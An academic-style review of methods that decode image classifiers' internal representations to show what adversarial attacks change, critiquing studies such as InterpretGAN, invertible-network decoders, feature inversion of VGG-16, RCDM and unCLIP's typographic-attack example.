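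The gradual change from 0 to 6 may partly reflect how well each generator imitates the classifier's remaining layers, rather than how the attack spreads through the classifier. At every layer, the label f(x) depends on the input only through l, so the objective requires the same label at Conv1 as at FC3. A generator that met it perfectly on attacked images would draw the wrong digit from Conv1 onwards, and the standard classifier's accuracy would be close to 3.5% at every layer. As Zheng and colleagues describe the training, the generators learn from the ordinary datasets, so they imitate the remaining layers imperfectly on attacked images. The deeper the layer, the less there is to imitate.

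The large score for Conv1, 1 − Acc₁, also assumes that a generator given the raw pixels would recover the true digit every time. If such a generator also got half the attacked digits wrong, the score would not be evidence about Conv1. Early layers usually keep most of the image, as the VGG19 reconstructions in *Readout Representation* suggest.

The re-classification test also uses the classifier that scored the generator's images during training. A standard classifier responds to patterns that people can't see, so the generator could in principle draw a normal-looking 0 with a faint pattern that makes the classifier label it a 6. The discriminator might not catch this. Having people or a separately trained classifier label the decoded images would show whether it happens.

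Researchers who reconstruct what a person saw from brain scans have run into the same problem. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* warned in 2018 that complex priors make reconstructions harder to interpret. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) attributed much of the apparent success of recent generative AI methods to similarities between training and test images and to details invented by the generator. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which shares authors with the 2024 paper, the scan may contribute no more than the category while the generator fills in a photorealistic picture. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, explains that as the information from the brain falls to nothing, the output becomes the generator's typical image of the inferred class.

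*BrainBits* (2024) proposes reporting a floor and a ceiling with every reconstruction. The floor is the score the generator reaches from its prior alone, which turned out to be higher than most people would expect. The ceiling is the score it would reach if it had exactly the right features. For InterpretGAN, a useful floor would be the score of a generator that receives only the predicted label. If that generator's 6s were as close to the attacked 0s as the 6s drawn from the deep layers, the deep-layer pictures would add no information beyond the label.

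### Separating what the network keeps from what it ignores

Many images share one representation z = Φ(x), because z leaves out whatever the classifier is invariant to. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, represent this missing information with a separate list of numbers, v, so that z and v together determine the image. They do not reward their decoder for the label.

They first train an autoencoder, which has nothing to do with the classifier. Its encoder E compresses an image into 128 numbers, z̄ = E(x), and its decoder D rebuilds the image from them. Since z̄ describes the whole image, it contains both what z records and what z leaves out. They then train an invertible network, t, which takes z̄, consults z, and outputs v = t(z̄ | z). Apart from a constant, its loss for each image is

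½‖t(z̄ | z)‖² − log |det ∇t(z̄ | z)|

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second pushes t to spread its outputs out, so that they don't all collapse to one point. When training succeeds, v follows the same bell-shaped distribution whatever z is, so v contains only the invariances and no information about z.

The network can also run backwards. Each of its 20 blocks splits the numbers into two halves, then scales and shifts one half by amounts computed from the other half and z. The half used for the computation is still there afterwards, so the step can be undone exactly. Given a representation z and any v, the decoded image is

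x̄ = D(t⁻¹(v | z))

Keeping z fixed and drawing several values of v produces images that the layer should represent in the same way. Whatever differs among them is information the layer has lost.

Rombach and colleagues tried a version of this on digits with random colours, where a good classifier should ignore colour. After 4,000 training steps, the classifier's representation accounted for 38.44% of the variation in background colour and 2.57% of the variation in digit class. After 36,000 steps, it accounted for 2.76% of the variation in colour and 36.08% of the variation in digit class. The method therefore gave the expected result on a task where we know roughly what the network should ignore.

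### The cat and the mountain lion

To examine an attack, they compute v from the clean image x and z* from the attacked image x*, and decode the two together:

v = t(E(x) | Φ(x)),  z* = Φ(x*),  x̄* = D(t⁻¹(v | z*))

The main example is a photograph that ResNet-101, a widely used classifier, correctly labels "siamese cat". After an FGSM attack, the photograph looks almost unchanged, but the network labels it "mountain lion". The pictures decoded from successive layers gradually look more like the wrong class, and those from the deep layers show a mountain lion. Four other examples follow the same pattern, with attacks that change the label from African wild dog to dhole, snow leopard to leopard, West Highland white terrier to Yorkshire terrier, and Blenheim spaniel to Japanese spaniel.

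In every example the wrong class is a similar-looking animal. The autoencoder was trained only on photographs of animals, mostly carnivorous mammals, so it could reconstruct little else. An attack that made the network label the cat a toaster would be a harder test, because the decoder would probably still produce an animal.

Holding v fixed improves on InterpretGAN. If each picture had a new v, the pose, lighting and background might differ by chance between the clean and attacked versions. With a single v, the difference between the two decoded pictures comes from the change from z to z*.

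The mountain lion comes from decoding the attacked photograph's z* with the clean image's v. The attacked photograph also has its own v, which is v* = t(E(x*) | z*). If we decode z* with v* instead, the steps through t cancel out and leave D(E(x*)), the autoencoder's ordinary copy of the attacked photograph. This copy should still show a Siamese cat, as long as the attack hasn't also fooled the autoencoder. The mountain lion therefore shows what a natural image with the attacked representation would look like if it kept the clean image's v.

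Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, ran a related experiment without a separate decoder. They built an invertible CIFAR-10 classifier that was 90.00% accurate on clean images. Its output contains the class scores and all the remaining information about the image, so it determines the image exactly. FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks all changed the remaining information as well as the class scores. When the researchers combined the attacked class scores with the clean remaining information, or the reverse, and ran the network backwards, they got images unlike any natural photograph. The images from the FGSM attacks were unrecognizable.

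The first of these combinations closely resembles the one that produced the mountain lion. The outcomes probably differ largely because Rombach and colleagues' decoder has an image prior, which lets it produce little except natural-looking animals, whereas Bai and colleagues' network has no prior. The comparison isn't exact, because training makes v independent of z, but nothing makes the remainder in Bai and colleagues' network independent of the class scores. Some combinations may be impossible for that reason alone.

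The loss also doesn't guarantee that a given v means the same thing for z and z*. Suppose we rotated v by an angle that depended on z. The length of v and the determinant would stay the same, so the loss would too, but a v that meant "facing left" for one z could mean "facing right" for another. Networks tend to learn smooth mappings, which should keep the meaning of v roughly stable when z changes a little, but an attack may change z a great deal in the deep layers.

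### A decoder that can only draw natural images

Rombach and colleagues deliberately restrict their decoder to images that are likely under the training distribution, which they note excludes adversarial ones. The decoder therefore has to produce an animal that would push z towards "mountain lion", rather than a strange pattern with the same effect.

Another of their experiments shows how much the decoder can add. They gave a standard ResNet-50 small patches of pure texture, with no whole object in view, and decoded its representation just before the final layer, this time using a pretrained image generator. The decoded images showed the objects that the textures came from. A second ResNet-50, trained on images with altered textures so that it relied on shape, did not recognize the patches. This is good evidence that the decoded images reflect real differences between classifiers. But the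 outlines in the first network's images came from the decoder, since the patches had none. The mountain lion's shape and face could likewise have come from the decoder if the attack affected only a few numbers in the representation that normally respond to its coat.

Viewers cannot detect this from the quality of the pictures. Rombach and colleagues measured how natural their reconstructions from AlexNet looked with the FID score, which is lower when a set of generated images is statistically closer to real ones. It was 23.6 for the fifth convolutional layer and 27.4 for the final output, which contains almost nothing but class probabilities. A 2016 decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox, which Rombach and colleagues rebuilt for comparison, scored 25.2 and 352.6 at the same two points. Its pictures stop looking natural when the representation holds too little information, so a viewer can see that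 something is missing. With the invertible network, finding this out requires drawing many values of v, and the procedure for attacked images uses only one.

### Does invariance make a layer vulnerable?

Rombach and colleagues also claim that the attack's ability to change a layer is "strongly correlated" with the layer's invariance. To measure invariance, they keep the image fixed, vary v, and compute how much z̄ varies. They divide this by the total variation when both the image and v change:

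E_x′[ Var_v t⁻¹(v | Φ(x′)) / Var_x,v t⁻¹(v | Φ(x)) ]

A share near 0 means the layer determines almost the whole image, and a share near 1 means it determines almost none of it. In ResNet-101, both this share and the visible change in the decoded pictures grow with depth. The paper attributes vulnerability to increasing invariance.

That goes beyond the evidence, because they give no correlation coefficient and judge the attack's effect from the pictures. The two quantities would also rise together even if neither caused the other. An early layer holds nearly every pixel, so its decoded picture has to look like the attacked photograph, which looks like a Siamese cat. A deep layer leaves more for the decoder to fill in, so the same attack can produce a more visible change. A better test would compare layers at the same depth in networks that differ in how much they discard. Zheng and colleagues'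 average-pooling experiment comes closer to this because it changed one operation and measured the effect on accuracy.

More recent methods score layers without reconstructing images. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measures how far an attack shifts a layer's activations, relative to their original size. This avoids the confound in InterpretGAN because it uses no generator. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) trains small functions to recover earlier layers' features from the last layer's, then flags an input when the recovered and actual features disagree.

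However, the size of a shift doesn't show how much it matters. *PASA-KV* (2026) attacked a model that generates actions from images and compared 30 of its layers. The correlation between a layer's shift and the strength of an attack on it was only 0.316 for the keys and 0.528 for the values, which are two parts of the representation. A large shift may be harmless if later stages make little use of the part that shifted.

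### Comparing the two methods on the three tests

InterpretGAN's round-trip results cover only labels, and because it was trained to match the label, success means little. Zheng and colleagues do not check whether a decoded image gives the same representation as the attacked input. They also give no re-classification figures for clean digits, which would show how many errors the generators make without an attack. Rombach and colleagues don't report feeding the mountain lion image back into ResNet-101. If the resulting representation were far from z*, the image would be a poor picture even of what the network computed.

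Neither group ran the full control test. For the digits, the most useful control would be adding or subtracting 0.3 at random from every pixel, because a change that large might confuse a generator without any attack. For the cat, one could decode a real photograph of a mountain lion using the Siamese cat's v. If the result matched the picture decoded from the attacked cat, that picture would contain nothing specific to the attack, as happened with the patch and the faint pixels. Fixing v removes chance differences between two pictures, but it doesn't replace these comparisons.

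The intervention test would have been fairly easy in both cases. Zheng and colleagues could have added a beard to the clean photograph of the woman and checked whether VGG16 changed its answer. Rombach and colleagues ran a similar test, but not on attacks. They edited attributes such as glasses, gender and smiling in photographs of faces and measured how much the output of FaceNet, a face-recognition network, changed. The output was especially sensitive to glasses and gender. This is good evidence about what FaceNet uses, because they changed the image and ran the network again. They did not test the differences between the cat and the mountain lion this way.

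### Later methods

In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) replace Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder and invertible network with a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator. They decoded 10,000 unattacked photographs from a late layer of three classifiers and ran the round-trip test. The classifier's first choice for the decoded image matched its first choice for the original in 63% of cases for ResNet50, 76% for ConvNeXt and 81% for SwinV2. The representations matched less well, with median cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.61, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

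Their appendix also contains the kind of floor that *BrainBits* recommends. They asked the diffusion model to draw each class from its name alone, without any representation. The three classifiers put these images in the named class 68%, 71% and 72% of the time. For ResNet50, the class name did slightly better than the full representation, although the figures are not perfectly comparable because these count the named class as the right answer and the earlier ones count the classifier's own first choice. A matching label is therefore weak evidence that a decoded picture is faithful, even when the decoder was not rewarded for producing a match.

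Neukirch and colleagues also had each classifier label the pictures decoded from the other two. The labels still matched well, so the pictures don't rely on quirks of one classifier. InterpretGAN lacks this check. To show what a concept in the representation looks like, they reduce it to 25% of its strength and decode the representation before and after the change with the same random seed, which serves much the same purpose as a fixed v. They did not test attacked images, and they say that the method still needs a way to detect representations outside its scope. Attacked representations may well fall outside it.

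Other recent methods make the change visible from the start. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) search the images a generative model can produce for one that changes the classifier's prediction, using digits and celebrity faces. The changed image gets a different label, so the result amounts to an intervention on the classifier. But it only shows which natural-looking changes would work, and an attacker who changes pixels directly is not limited to those.

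*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines reconstruction with more precise editing. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a representation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The method changes one feature in selected parts of an image and decodes the result to see what the feature looks like. To apply this to an attack, someone would have to find the features that the perturbation raised, reset them to their clean values, and check whether the classifier returned to "siamese cat". If it did, the decoded images could help show what those features respond to.

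## Reconstructions that still show the original object

Unlike the Siamese cat, which decoded to a mountain lion, many attacked images in two studies (2019 and 2021) decoded to something close to the original object, even though the classifier had changed its label. If these reconstructions are accurate, an attacker can change the label without replacing the object's features with those of another class.

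### Inverting VGG-16 under attack

In *FDA*, Ganeshan, Vivek B.S. and Babu (2019) asked whether the deep features of an attacked image still hold usable information about the clean one. They inverted the features of VGG-16 layer by layer, using Mahendran and Vedaldi's regularised search with an added step that rebalances the gradients. Their PGD attack targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The pictures recovered from the attacked features looked much like those from the clean features. They found the same in a late layer of another classifier, Inception-V3.

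Their explanation is that ordinary attacks optimise only the classifier's output. Such an attack gains nothing by disturbing the features more than it must to change the label. To show the contrast, they built an attack that goes after the features and ignores the label, which they call the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA). At each non-linear step i of the network, it splits the clean image's activations into those above the average for their position, Hᵢ, and those below it, Lᵢ. It then searches within the limit ε for the image that maximises

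Σᵢ ( log ‖activations in Lᵢ‖ − log ‖activations in Hᵢ‖ )

FDA weakens strong activations and strengthens weak ones at every layer at once. It treats the strong activations as the ones that support the current label, which the researchers acknowledge is an approximation. When they inverted the features of FDA-attacked images, the reconstructions from later layers had lost most of the original object.

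The FDA pictures also serve as a control for the PGD pictures. Both came from the same search with the same image prior, so the prior alone can't explain why the PGD pictures look clean. But this kind of search is biased against fine patterns and does not match its target exactly, so the pictures may not show some of what PGD changed.

### How much of the object survives

Ganeshan and colleagues also measured the damage without reconstructing images. They used cosine distance to compare the clean and attacked features just before the class scores. This distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. They also recorded the new label's rank among the 1,000 classes for the clean image, and how far the old label fell after the attack. Finally, they gave the attacked images to Show and Tell, a captioning system built on a fine-tuned copy of Inception-V3,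 and used CIDEr to score the captions by their overlap with captions people wrote.

The table gives their averages for Inception-V3. The first three columns of figures use ε = 4 (out of 255) and five steps, and the last two use ε = 8 and ten steps.

| Attack | Labels changed | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank | Cosine distance | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 103.2 |
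| PGD away from the predicted class | 99.2% | 62 | 525 | 0.51 | 48.0 |
| PGD with a Carlini-Wagner objective | 99.1% | 22 | 64 | 0.41 | – |
| PGD towards the least likely class | 89.1% | 599 | 92 | 0.49 | 47.1 |
| FDA | 99.8% | 550 | 669 | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| White noise as input | – | – | – | – | 2.8 |

The captions only partly support what the pictures suggest. PGD removed a little over half of the caption score, while FDA brought it almost down to the level of white noise. The attacker knew only the original Inception-V3, so some of the PGD perturbation's effect may have been lost on the fine-tuned copy. With access to the captioning system itself, PGD cut the score from 94.9 to 31.7 and FDA cut it to 4.1. Much of the original content survives PGD, but the paper's description of the inverted pictures as "remarkably similar" overstates how much.

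The other columns are poor predictors of how much information about the original object survives. FDA moves the features only slightly further than the PGD attack that pushes away from the predicted class, 0.55 against 0.51, yet its captions score about a tenth as much. On ResNet-152 the gap in distance is larger, 0.81 against 0.49. The two PGD attacks with caption scores produce about equally good captions, although one leaves the old label ranked 525th and the other 92nd. A classifier's features can therefore hold much of what another system needs to describe the object even when the classifier ranks the original label very low.

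These reconstructions are evidence that an attack need not erase the object, but they reveal little about what the attack used instead. In the earlier worked example, a reconstruction that kept the visible patch would correctly rule out the patch as what the attack used, but would not show the faint pixels that the attacker lowered.

### Rebuilding photographs from the class scores

A classifier's last numbers before it chooses a label are its logits, one raw score per class. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, rebuilt images of 64 by 64 pixels from the 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier. They adapted BigGAN, a generator that normally draws a picture from a class name, and gave it the logits instead, along with 120 random numbers for variety. Its opponent, the discriminator, scores an image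 x for logits z by

D(x, z) = (w + Wz)ᵀ Ψ(x)

where Ψ(x) is the discriminator's own list of features for the image. The part with w judges whether the image looks real, and the part with Wz judges whether it fits the logits. Unlike InterpretGAN, which rewarded its generator when the classifier returned the same label, this discriminator learns from real photographs and their logits which images go with which scores.

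Teterwak and colleagues used a standard ResNet-152, a robust ResNet-152 and a standard Inception-V3. The rebuilt images kept colours, textures and backgrounds but often lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects.

Logits can preserve this much information about the original object because the label depends only on which score is largest. Suppose "fire engine" scores 12.0 and "tow truck" scores 11.5. An attack that lowers the first by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3 changes the label. The other 998 scores stay the same, so the generator, which receives all 1,000, will probably produce a similar picture.

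Teterwak and colleagues attacked photographs using FGSM with ε at 0.1 and selected those that fooled both ResNets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that ε is about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 14 times the step that got the panda classified as a gibbon. The robust classifier's reconstructions stayed about as faithful as those of the clean photographs, but some of the standard classifier's did not. One fire engine changed colour and shape so much that it no longer looked like one, though the researchers do not describe it as turning into the wrong class.

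The generator for standard logits may spoil a fire engine after any large enough disturbance, so it is doubtful that the spoiled reconstruction shows the attack in particular. In another experiment in the same paper, Teterwak and colleagues added random noise directly to the logits while holding the generator's own random numbers fixed. The content of the reconstructions changed much more for the standard classifier than for the robust one. Reconstructing the same photograph after adding random noise of 0.1 per pixel would be a better comparison.

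They also added a constant to every logit, which cannot change the label or any of the probabilities. With the robust classifier, this changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions, and in a hockey scene three players seemed to merge into one. A visible difference between two reconstructions may therefore be unrelated to the label.

### Misclassified photographs and the decision boundary

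Ordinary errors are a useful comparison because they involve no attacker. Teterwak and colleagues found that reconstructions of misclassified photographs were about as faithful as the others, as far as they could judge by eye. They had expected that the reconstructions might shift towards the wrong object.

They infer that the embedding is sound and the decision boundary is misplaced. The embedding is the image's position in feature space, and the boundary is the surface that separates the classes. On this account, the photograph of a fire engine lands near other fire engines but on the wrong side of the boundary. For the robust classifier, the same account fits the attacked images, because their reconstructions resembled those of ordinary errors.

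This is difficult to apply to logits because nothing learned comes after them. The label is the largest score, so any badly drawn boundary must already be in the weights that compute the scores. A safer claim is that the logits hold enough information to identify the object, and that taking the largest score fails to use it. Someone could test this by training a second classifier on the logits alone and checking how many of the misclassified photographs it gets right.

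The inference also depends on the reconstructions being faithful to the logits, and a picture that resembles the photograph might not be.

### A weak round trip

Teterwak and colleagues fed reconstructions of 500 unattacked photographs, from 50 classes, back into the classifiers. The robust ResNet-152 gave the reconstruction the original's label 54% of the time when it had classified the original correctly, and 35% of the time when it had not. For the standard ResNet-152, the figures were 49.3% and 29.9%.

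With 1,000 possible labels, these rates are far above chance, so the reconstructions carry a lot of class information. Some of the failures may be minor, because ImageNet contains many similar breeds of dog. Still, when the classifier labels a photograph correctly, it gives the reconstruction a different label about half the time. So even without an attack, a reconstruction that looks like a fire engine is weak evidence about how the classifier represents the input.

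The figures for misclassified photographs are more damaging, because in roughly two cases out of three the classifier does not repeat its mistake when it sees the reconstruction. The generator has left out or redrawn whatever caused the error. The reconstruction may look right for that reason, and if so, it cannot show that the embedding was sound. The same could be true of the attacked images, which the round-trip figures do not cover.

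Teterwak and colleagues think the robust classifier's higher figures mean that its reconstructions better preserve the features used for classification. They may be right, but the sample is small. Even if each group had contained all 500 photographs, the gap between 54% and 49.3% would be only about one and a half standard errors.

Measures of visual similarity can disagree, so they don't replace the round trip. Four people compared reconstructions with the originals and preferred the new method to an older one by Dosovitskiy and Brox in 87.5% of cases. The older method scored slightly better on LPIPS, an automatic measure of perceptual distance, probably because it trains on a very similar measure. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports a similar conflict for its own inversion of a ResNet-50. Its reconstructions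 are better on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet by structural similarity (67.6 against 41.7, higher is better) but much worse by LPIPS (85.4 against 43.0, lower is better).

The result of the round trip also depends on which classifier is used. Research on privacy attacks, which try to recover faces from a face-recognition model, commonly uses a separate classifier to test whether a recovered face is recognizable. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) scores the same recovered faces with both a standard and an adversarially trained classifier, because a classifier that relies on different features from the model under attack may miss facial structure that people can see. If two such classifiers recognized the fire engine and the original classifier did not, the failed round trip would be due more to the original classifier's peculiarities than to a bad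 picture.

### Why a search through a standard classifier finds an attack

Search-based inversion shows the difference between standard and robust classifiers most clearly. Engstrom and colleagues explain it by treating robustness as a prior that goes into the network during training, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi put theirs into the search. Robust training chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

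min_θ E[ max_δ L(x + δ, y; θ) ],  with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

For each training image, the inner step finds the worst small perturbation, and the outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. People don't notice such perturbations, so the differences that still affect a network trained to ignore them are more likely to be visible.

A rough calculation shows how this affects inversion. Close to an image x, a small change δ moves the representation by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives. Let σ be the largest distance that a change of length 1 can move it. To shift the representation by Δz, the search then needs a change of at least

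‖δ‖ ≥ ‖Δz‖ / σ

In a standard classifier, σ is large, and the directions that achieve it are faint patterns. Gradient descent tends to follow these directions first, so it can match the target representation before the image visibly changes. Robust training makes σ smaller, so the search has to change the image more to match the target.

In the worked example, the standard classifier adds up the patch and 100 faint pixels, so σ is √101, or about 10. Moving the sum from 3 to −3 takes a change of length 0.6 spread evenly over all the values, so the patch hardly changes. A robust classifier for the same images would use only the patch, for which σ is 1. To reach the value for class −1, the search would have to move the patch from +1 to −1, a visible change of length 2.

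Engstrom and colleagues measured the same effect in ResNet-50s that sorted photographs into nine broad classes. They limited how far the search could move from its starting photograph. With the standard network, the search nearly reached the target's representation while staying close to the starting photograph. With the robust network, it could not get close to that representation until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training, and some visible features of the target appeared even under a tight limit. The robust network's inversions also resembled their targets when the targets were photographs of classes outside its training set.

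A search through a standard classifier can return adversarial near-copies, which also pass the round-trip test because the search works by matching the representation. Starting from random noise doesn't avoid the problem. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) shows three searches from different random starts whose results match the target features about equally well but barely resemble the original input.

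Shu's method works backwards from the selected feature one step at a time instead of searching. It uses the network's derivatives at the original image and linear corrections fitted in advance. The result depends on that image as well as the feature, so a reconstruction from an attacked photograph would use that photograph's derivatives. Shu does not treat the resulting picture as a cause of the network's decision. To find out which features matter, he intervenes on groups of them inside the network. Intervening on the groups he ranked as most supportive of the prediction reduced its margin more than intervening on random groups did in all 48 settings tested.

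### More information or better gradients

Robust classifiers could give better pictures because their features may hold more information about the photograph, or because their gradients may guide the search through more visible changes.

Teterwak and colleagues trained a generator that produces a picture without following the classifier's gradients, so it isolates the first reason. The same four people judged the robust ResNet's reconstruction closer to the original than the standard ResNet's in 76.5% of comparisons. This suggests that the robust logits contain more information, at least of a kind that a generator can use.

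*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model's gradients affect what a reconstruction shows. The paper inverted CLIP, an encoder that represents images and text in a shared space, by adjusting a grey image until its representation pointed the same way as a photograph's. This produced only adversarial noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognizable picture of the right content with a robust version.

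The robust version is CLIP fine-tuned so that an attacked image's representation stays close to the one the original encoder gives the clean image. The two encoders therefore represent a clean photograph in roughly the same way, so the search has a similar target in both. Its failure with ordinary CLIP mostly shows that it found an easier way to match that target, not that the representation lacks the object. The two explanations are compatible, and both effects are probably real.

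Like adversarial training, using several networks can close off that easier route. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images matched to the late layers of a single network look unrecognizable to people. Matching several networks in turn can give natural-looking images, because a faint pattern that matches one network often fails to match the others.

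### What a robust classifier can stand in for

Engstrom and colleagues inverted a robust classifier without a regulariser or a trained decoder, so no added prior shaped their pictures. But a robust classifier is a different network from the standard classifier that was attacked. Training has suppressed its response to the faint patterns that attacks on standard classifiers exploit. Robust classifiers are therefore useful for tasks such as building data sets without those patterns, but their cleaner pictures are a poor guide to how the attack worked.

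In *Interpretable Computer Vision Models through Adversarial Training*, Boychev (2023) trained a standard and a robust ResNet-50 on 150 ImageNet classes. The robust network's inversions were much closer to the originals, at a distance of 12.8 against 23.3 in one set of examples, as measured by a separate network. But it was less accurate, classifying 55.8% of clean test images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the standard network.

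Inverting a robust classifier doesn't give a clear picture of every image. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) started from random noise and inverted networks that had learned robustness from a robust teacher. The reconstructions kept clear object shapes for images that the student could learn to classify robustly, but not for the rest. A blurred or distorted reconstruction of an attacked image may therefore be due to a difficult photograph, so researchers have to invert the clean version in the same way before attributing the distortion to the attack. Teterwak and colleagues showed the clean and attacked reconstructions side by side, so their fire engine is at least evidence that the perturbation changed something.

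## Diffusion decoders and attacks on image encoders

Most of the decoders described so far produce one image from each representation. A diffusion model can produce any number, and comparing them helps to separate what the representation records from what the decoder adds. Between 2021 and 2023, three groups used such decoders on attacked images. One group's decoder reconstructed a dog as a lion, another's reconstructed an apple labelled "iPod" as an apple, and the third's reconstructed a set of photographs as whatever the attacker had chosen.

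### Many pictures from one vector

A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise in a photograph as more and more noise is added. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step, until a picture is left.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, gave such a model an extra input, the representation h that a fixed encoder f computes for a photograph. They call the result RCDM, for representation-conditioned diffusion model. Each new starting noise produces another image from, approximately, the distribution

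p( x | f(x) = h )

The least-squares decoder outputs the blurred average of this distribution, whereas RCDM draws individual images from it, so each one is sharp. Bordes and colleagues treat the features that stay the same across these images as encoded in h and those that vary as lost.

Their encoders were mostly ResNet-50s, which represent an image as a vector of 2,048 numbers. One was trained with class labels. The others were self-supervised, so they learned from unlabelled photographs, largely by giving similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Samples from the self-supervised vectors kept an animal's pose and size and much of the background, while the supervised vector constrained the picture much less. Self-supervised training also uses a small extra network, the projector, which researchers usually discard afterwards. Samples from the projector's output varied far more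 than samples from the encoder's vector, and linear classifiers trained on that output were about 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate. This supports the idea that varied samples mean lost information.

If the samples have different backgrounds but all give the same h, h can't determine the background. If a property is the same in every sample, h may encode it, but it may also come from the decoder's image prior. In the worked example with the patch and the faint pixels, every sample drawn for z = −3 would have a reversed patch, while individual faint pixels would vary almost as much as they do in ordinary images. A viewer would conclude that z records the patch, even though the patch in the attacked image is still +1.

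### The dog and the lion

Bordes and colleagues repeated Rombach and colleagues' experiment, which had turned a Siamese cat into a mountain lion. A self-supervised encoder has no class labels to attack, so they trained a linear classifier on each encoder's representation. They then used FGSM to attack the encoder and classifier together, with "lion" as the target class, and decoded the attacked photograph's representation.

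With the supervised ResNet-50, perturbations with ε too small to change the photograph noticeably produced both a lion label and decoded samples of lions. With encoders trained by the self-supervised methods SimCLR and SwAV, the samples still showed dogs until the perturbation became visible, at ε above 0.5 according to the appendix. The paper concludes that self-supervised representations appear more robust to small perturbations.

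This evidence consists of single photographs of dogs attacked at several values of ε. The paper reports neither success rates nor the pixel scale for ε. An ε of 0.5 is half the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but about 29 of the 255 brightness levels if they are standardised, as is common for ResNets.

A bigger problem is that the attack on the self-supervised encoders had not reached its target. At the smaller values of ε, their classifiers still labelled the photograph as the original breed or another breed of dog. The decoded dogs therefore don't show that an attack can change the label to "lion" while leaving the dog's features in place. Where the label changed to another breed, a picture of a dog fits both labels.

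A better comparison would be to attack each encoder until its classifier predicted "lion" and then decode the representation. PGD might well cause that prediction at a smaller ε than FGSM. If the samples still showed dogs, that would be good evidence that the self-supervised representation still encodes the dog when the label is wrong.

Bordes and colleagues ran a round-trip test, but only on clean images. They encoded the samples and ranked the original photograph among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how near it was to them. A rank of 1 means that the original was the nearest. The mean rank was 1.00 for DINO and Barlow Twins, two other self-supervised methods, 1.01 for SwAV and 1.16 for SimCLR. It was 5.65 for the supervised encoder, so the decoder was least faithful for the encoder that produced the lion.

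Even a rank of 1 is a loose standard, because a sample only has to be closer to its own original than to any other photograph in the set. A more useful check for the attack would be whether the decoded lion image's representation is closer to that of the attacked dog image or to those of ordinary lion images.

Another of their experiments shows why a decoder trained on ordinary photographs may misrepresent an attacked one. They gave an RCDM decoder trained on ImageNet the DINO representations of segmentation masks, images of street scenes in which flat colours mark the kinds of object, and it redrew them badly. A second decoder, trained on masks but using the same encoder, redrew them almost exactly, which shows that the encoder had kept the information and the first decoder had not learned to draw it.

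The same could be true of the supervised encoder and the attacked dog. Training a new decoder on attacked photographs and their representations would test this. If it reconstructed new attacked dogs as dogs, the representation would still contain the dog, and the lion would have appeared partly because the original decoder draws only natural images.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding, the vector that represents the whole image, with the embeddings of possible text labels. This leaves it open to typographic attacks. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of attacks on household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first showing that a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on it. The label is plainly visible, so the attack is not a small perturbation in the sense of ε.

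Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, built unCLIP, the design behind the image generator DALL·E 2. It includes a diffusion model that decodes CLIP's image embeddings. They tried it on photographs of a Granny Smith apple and also report the probabilities that CLIP gave to three labels:

| Photograph | Granny Smith | iPod | Pizza |
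|---|---|---|---|
| No written label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Written label "iPod" | 0.02% | 99.98% | 0% |
| Written label "pizza" | 94.33% | 0% | 5.66% |

The decoder still mostly drew apples and never drew an iPod. The "pizza" label failed to fool this version of CLIP, so the finding is based on one successful attack.

CLIP's arithmetic shows how an apple could survive in the embedding. Let z be the image's embedding, and let t₁ and t₂ be the text embeddings of "Granny Smith" and "iPod", all scaled to length 1. Then

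log( p(iPod) / p(Granny Smith) ) = s · z · (t₂ − t₁)

where s is a fixed scaling factor. The choice between the two labels depends on z only through its component in one direction, t₂ − t₁. The embedding here has 1,024 numbers, and Ramesh and colleagues found that 319 directions are enough to preserve nearly all of its information. The rest of the embedding can describe a green apple in detail without affecting the choice.

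The probabilities also exaggerate how far the embedding has moved. Odds of 99.98 to 0.02 are about 5,000 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 5,000 is about 8.5. If s is about 100 here, as it is in the CLIP models that OpenAI released, the photograph's cosine similarity to "iPod" exceeds its similarity to "Granny Smith" by only 0.085. That difference is still meaningful, since in ImageBind, a related encoder discussed below, photographs average a similarity of 0.29 to their correct labels and 0.09 to randomly chosen ones.

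*Dyslexify* (2025) provides evidence that the representation also contains the written word. The researchers pasted the names of wrong classes onto photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, then trained linear classifiers on the layers of several CLIP models to identify the word. At the last layer, these classifiers were more than 99% accurate for every model tested. So the representation can hold both the object and the word, although CLIP's answer depends only on their relative strength along a few directions.

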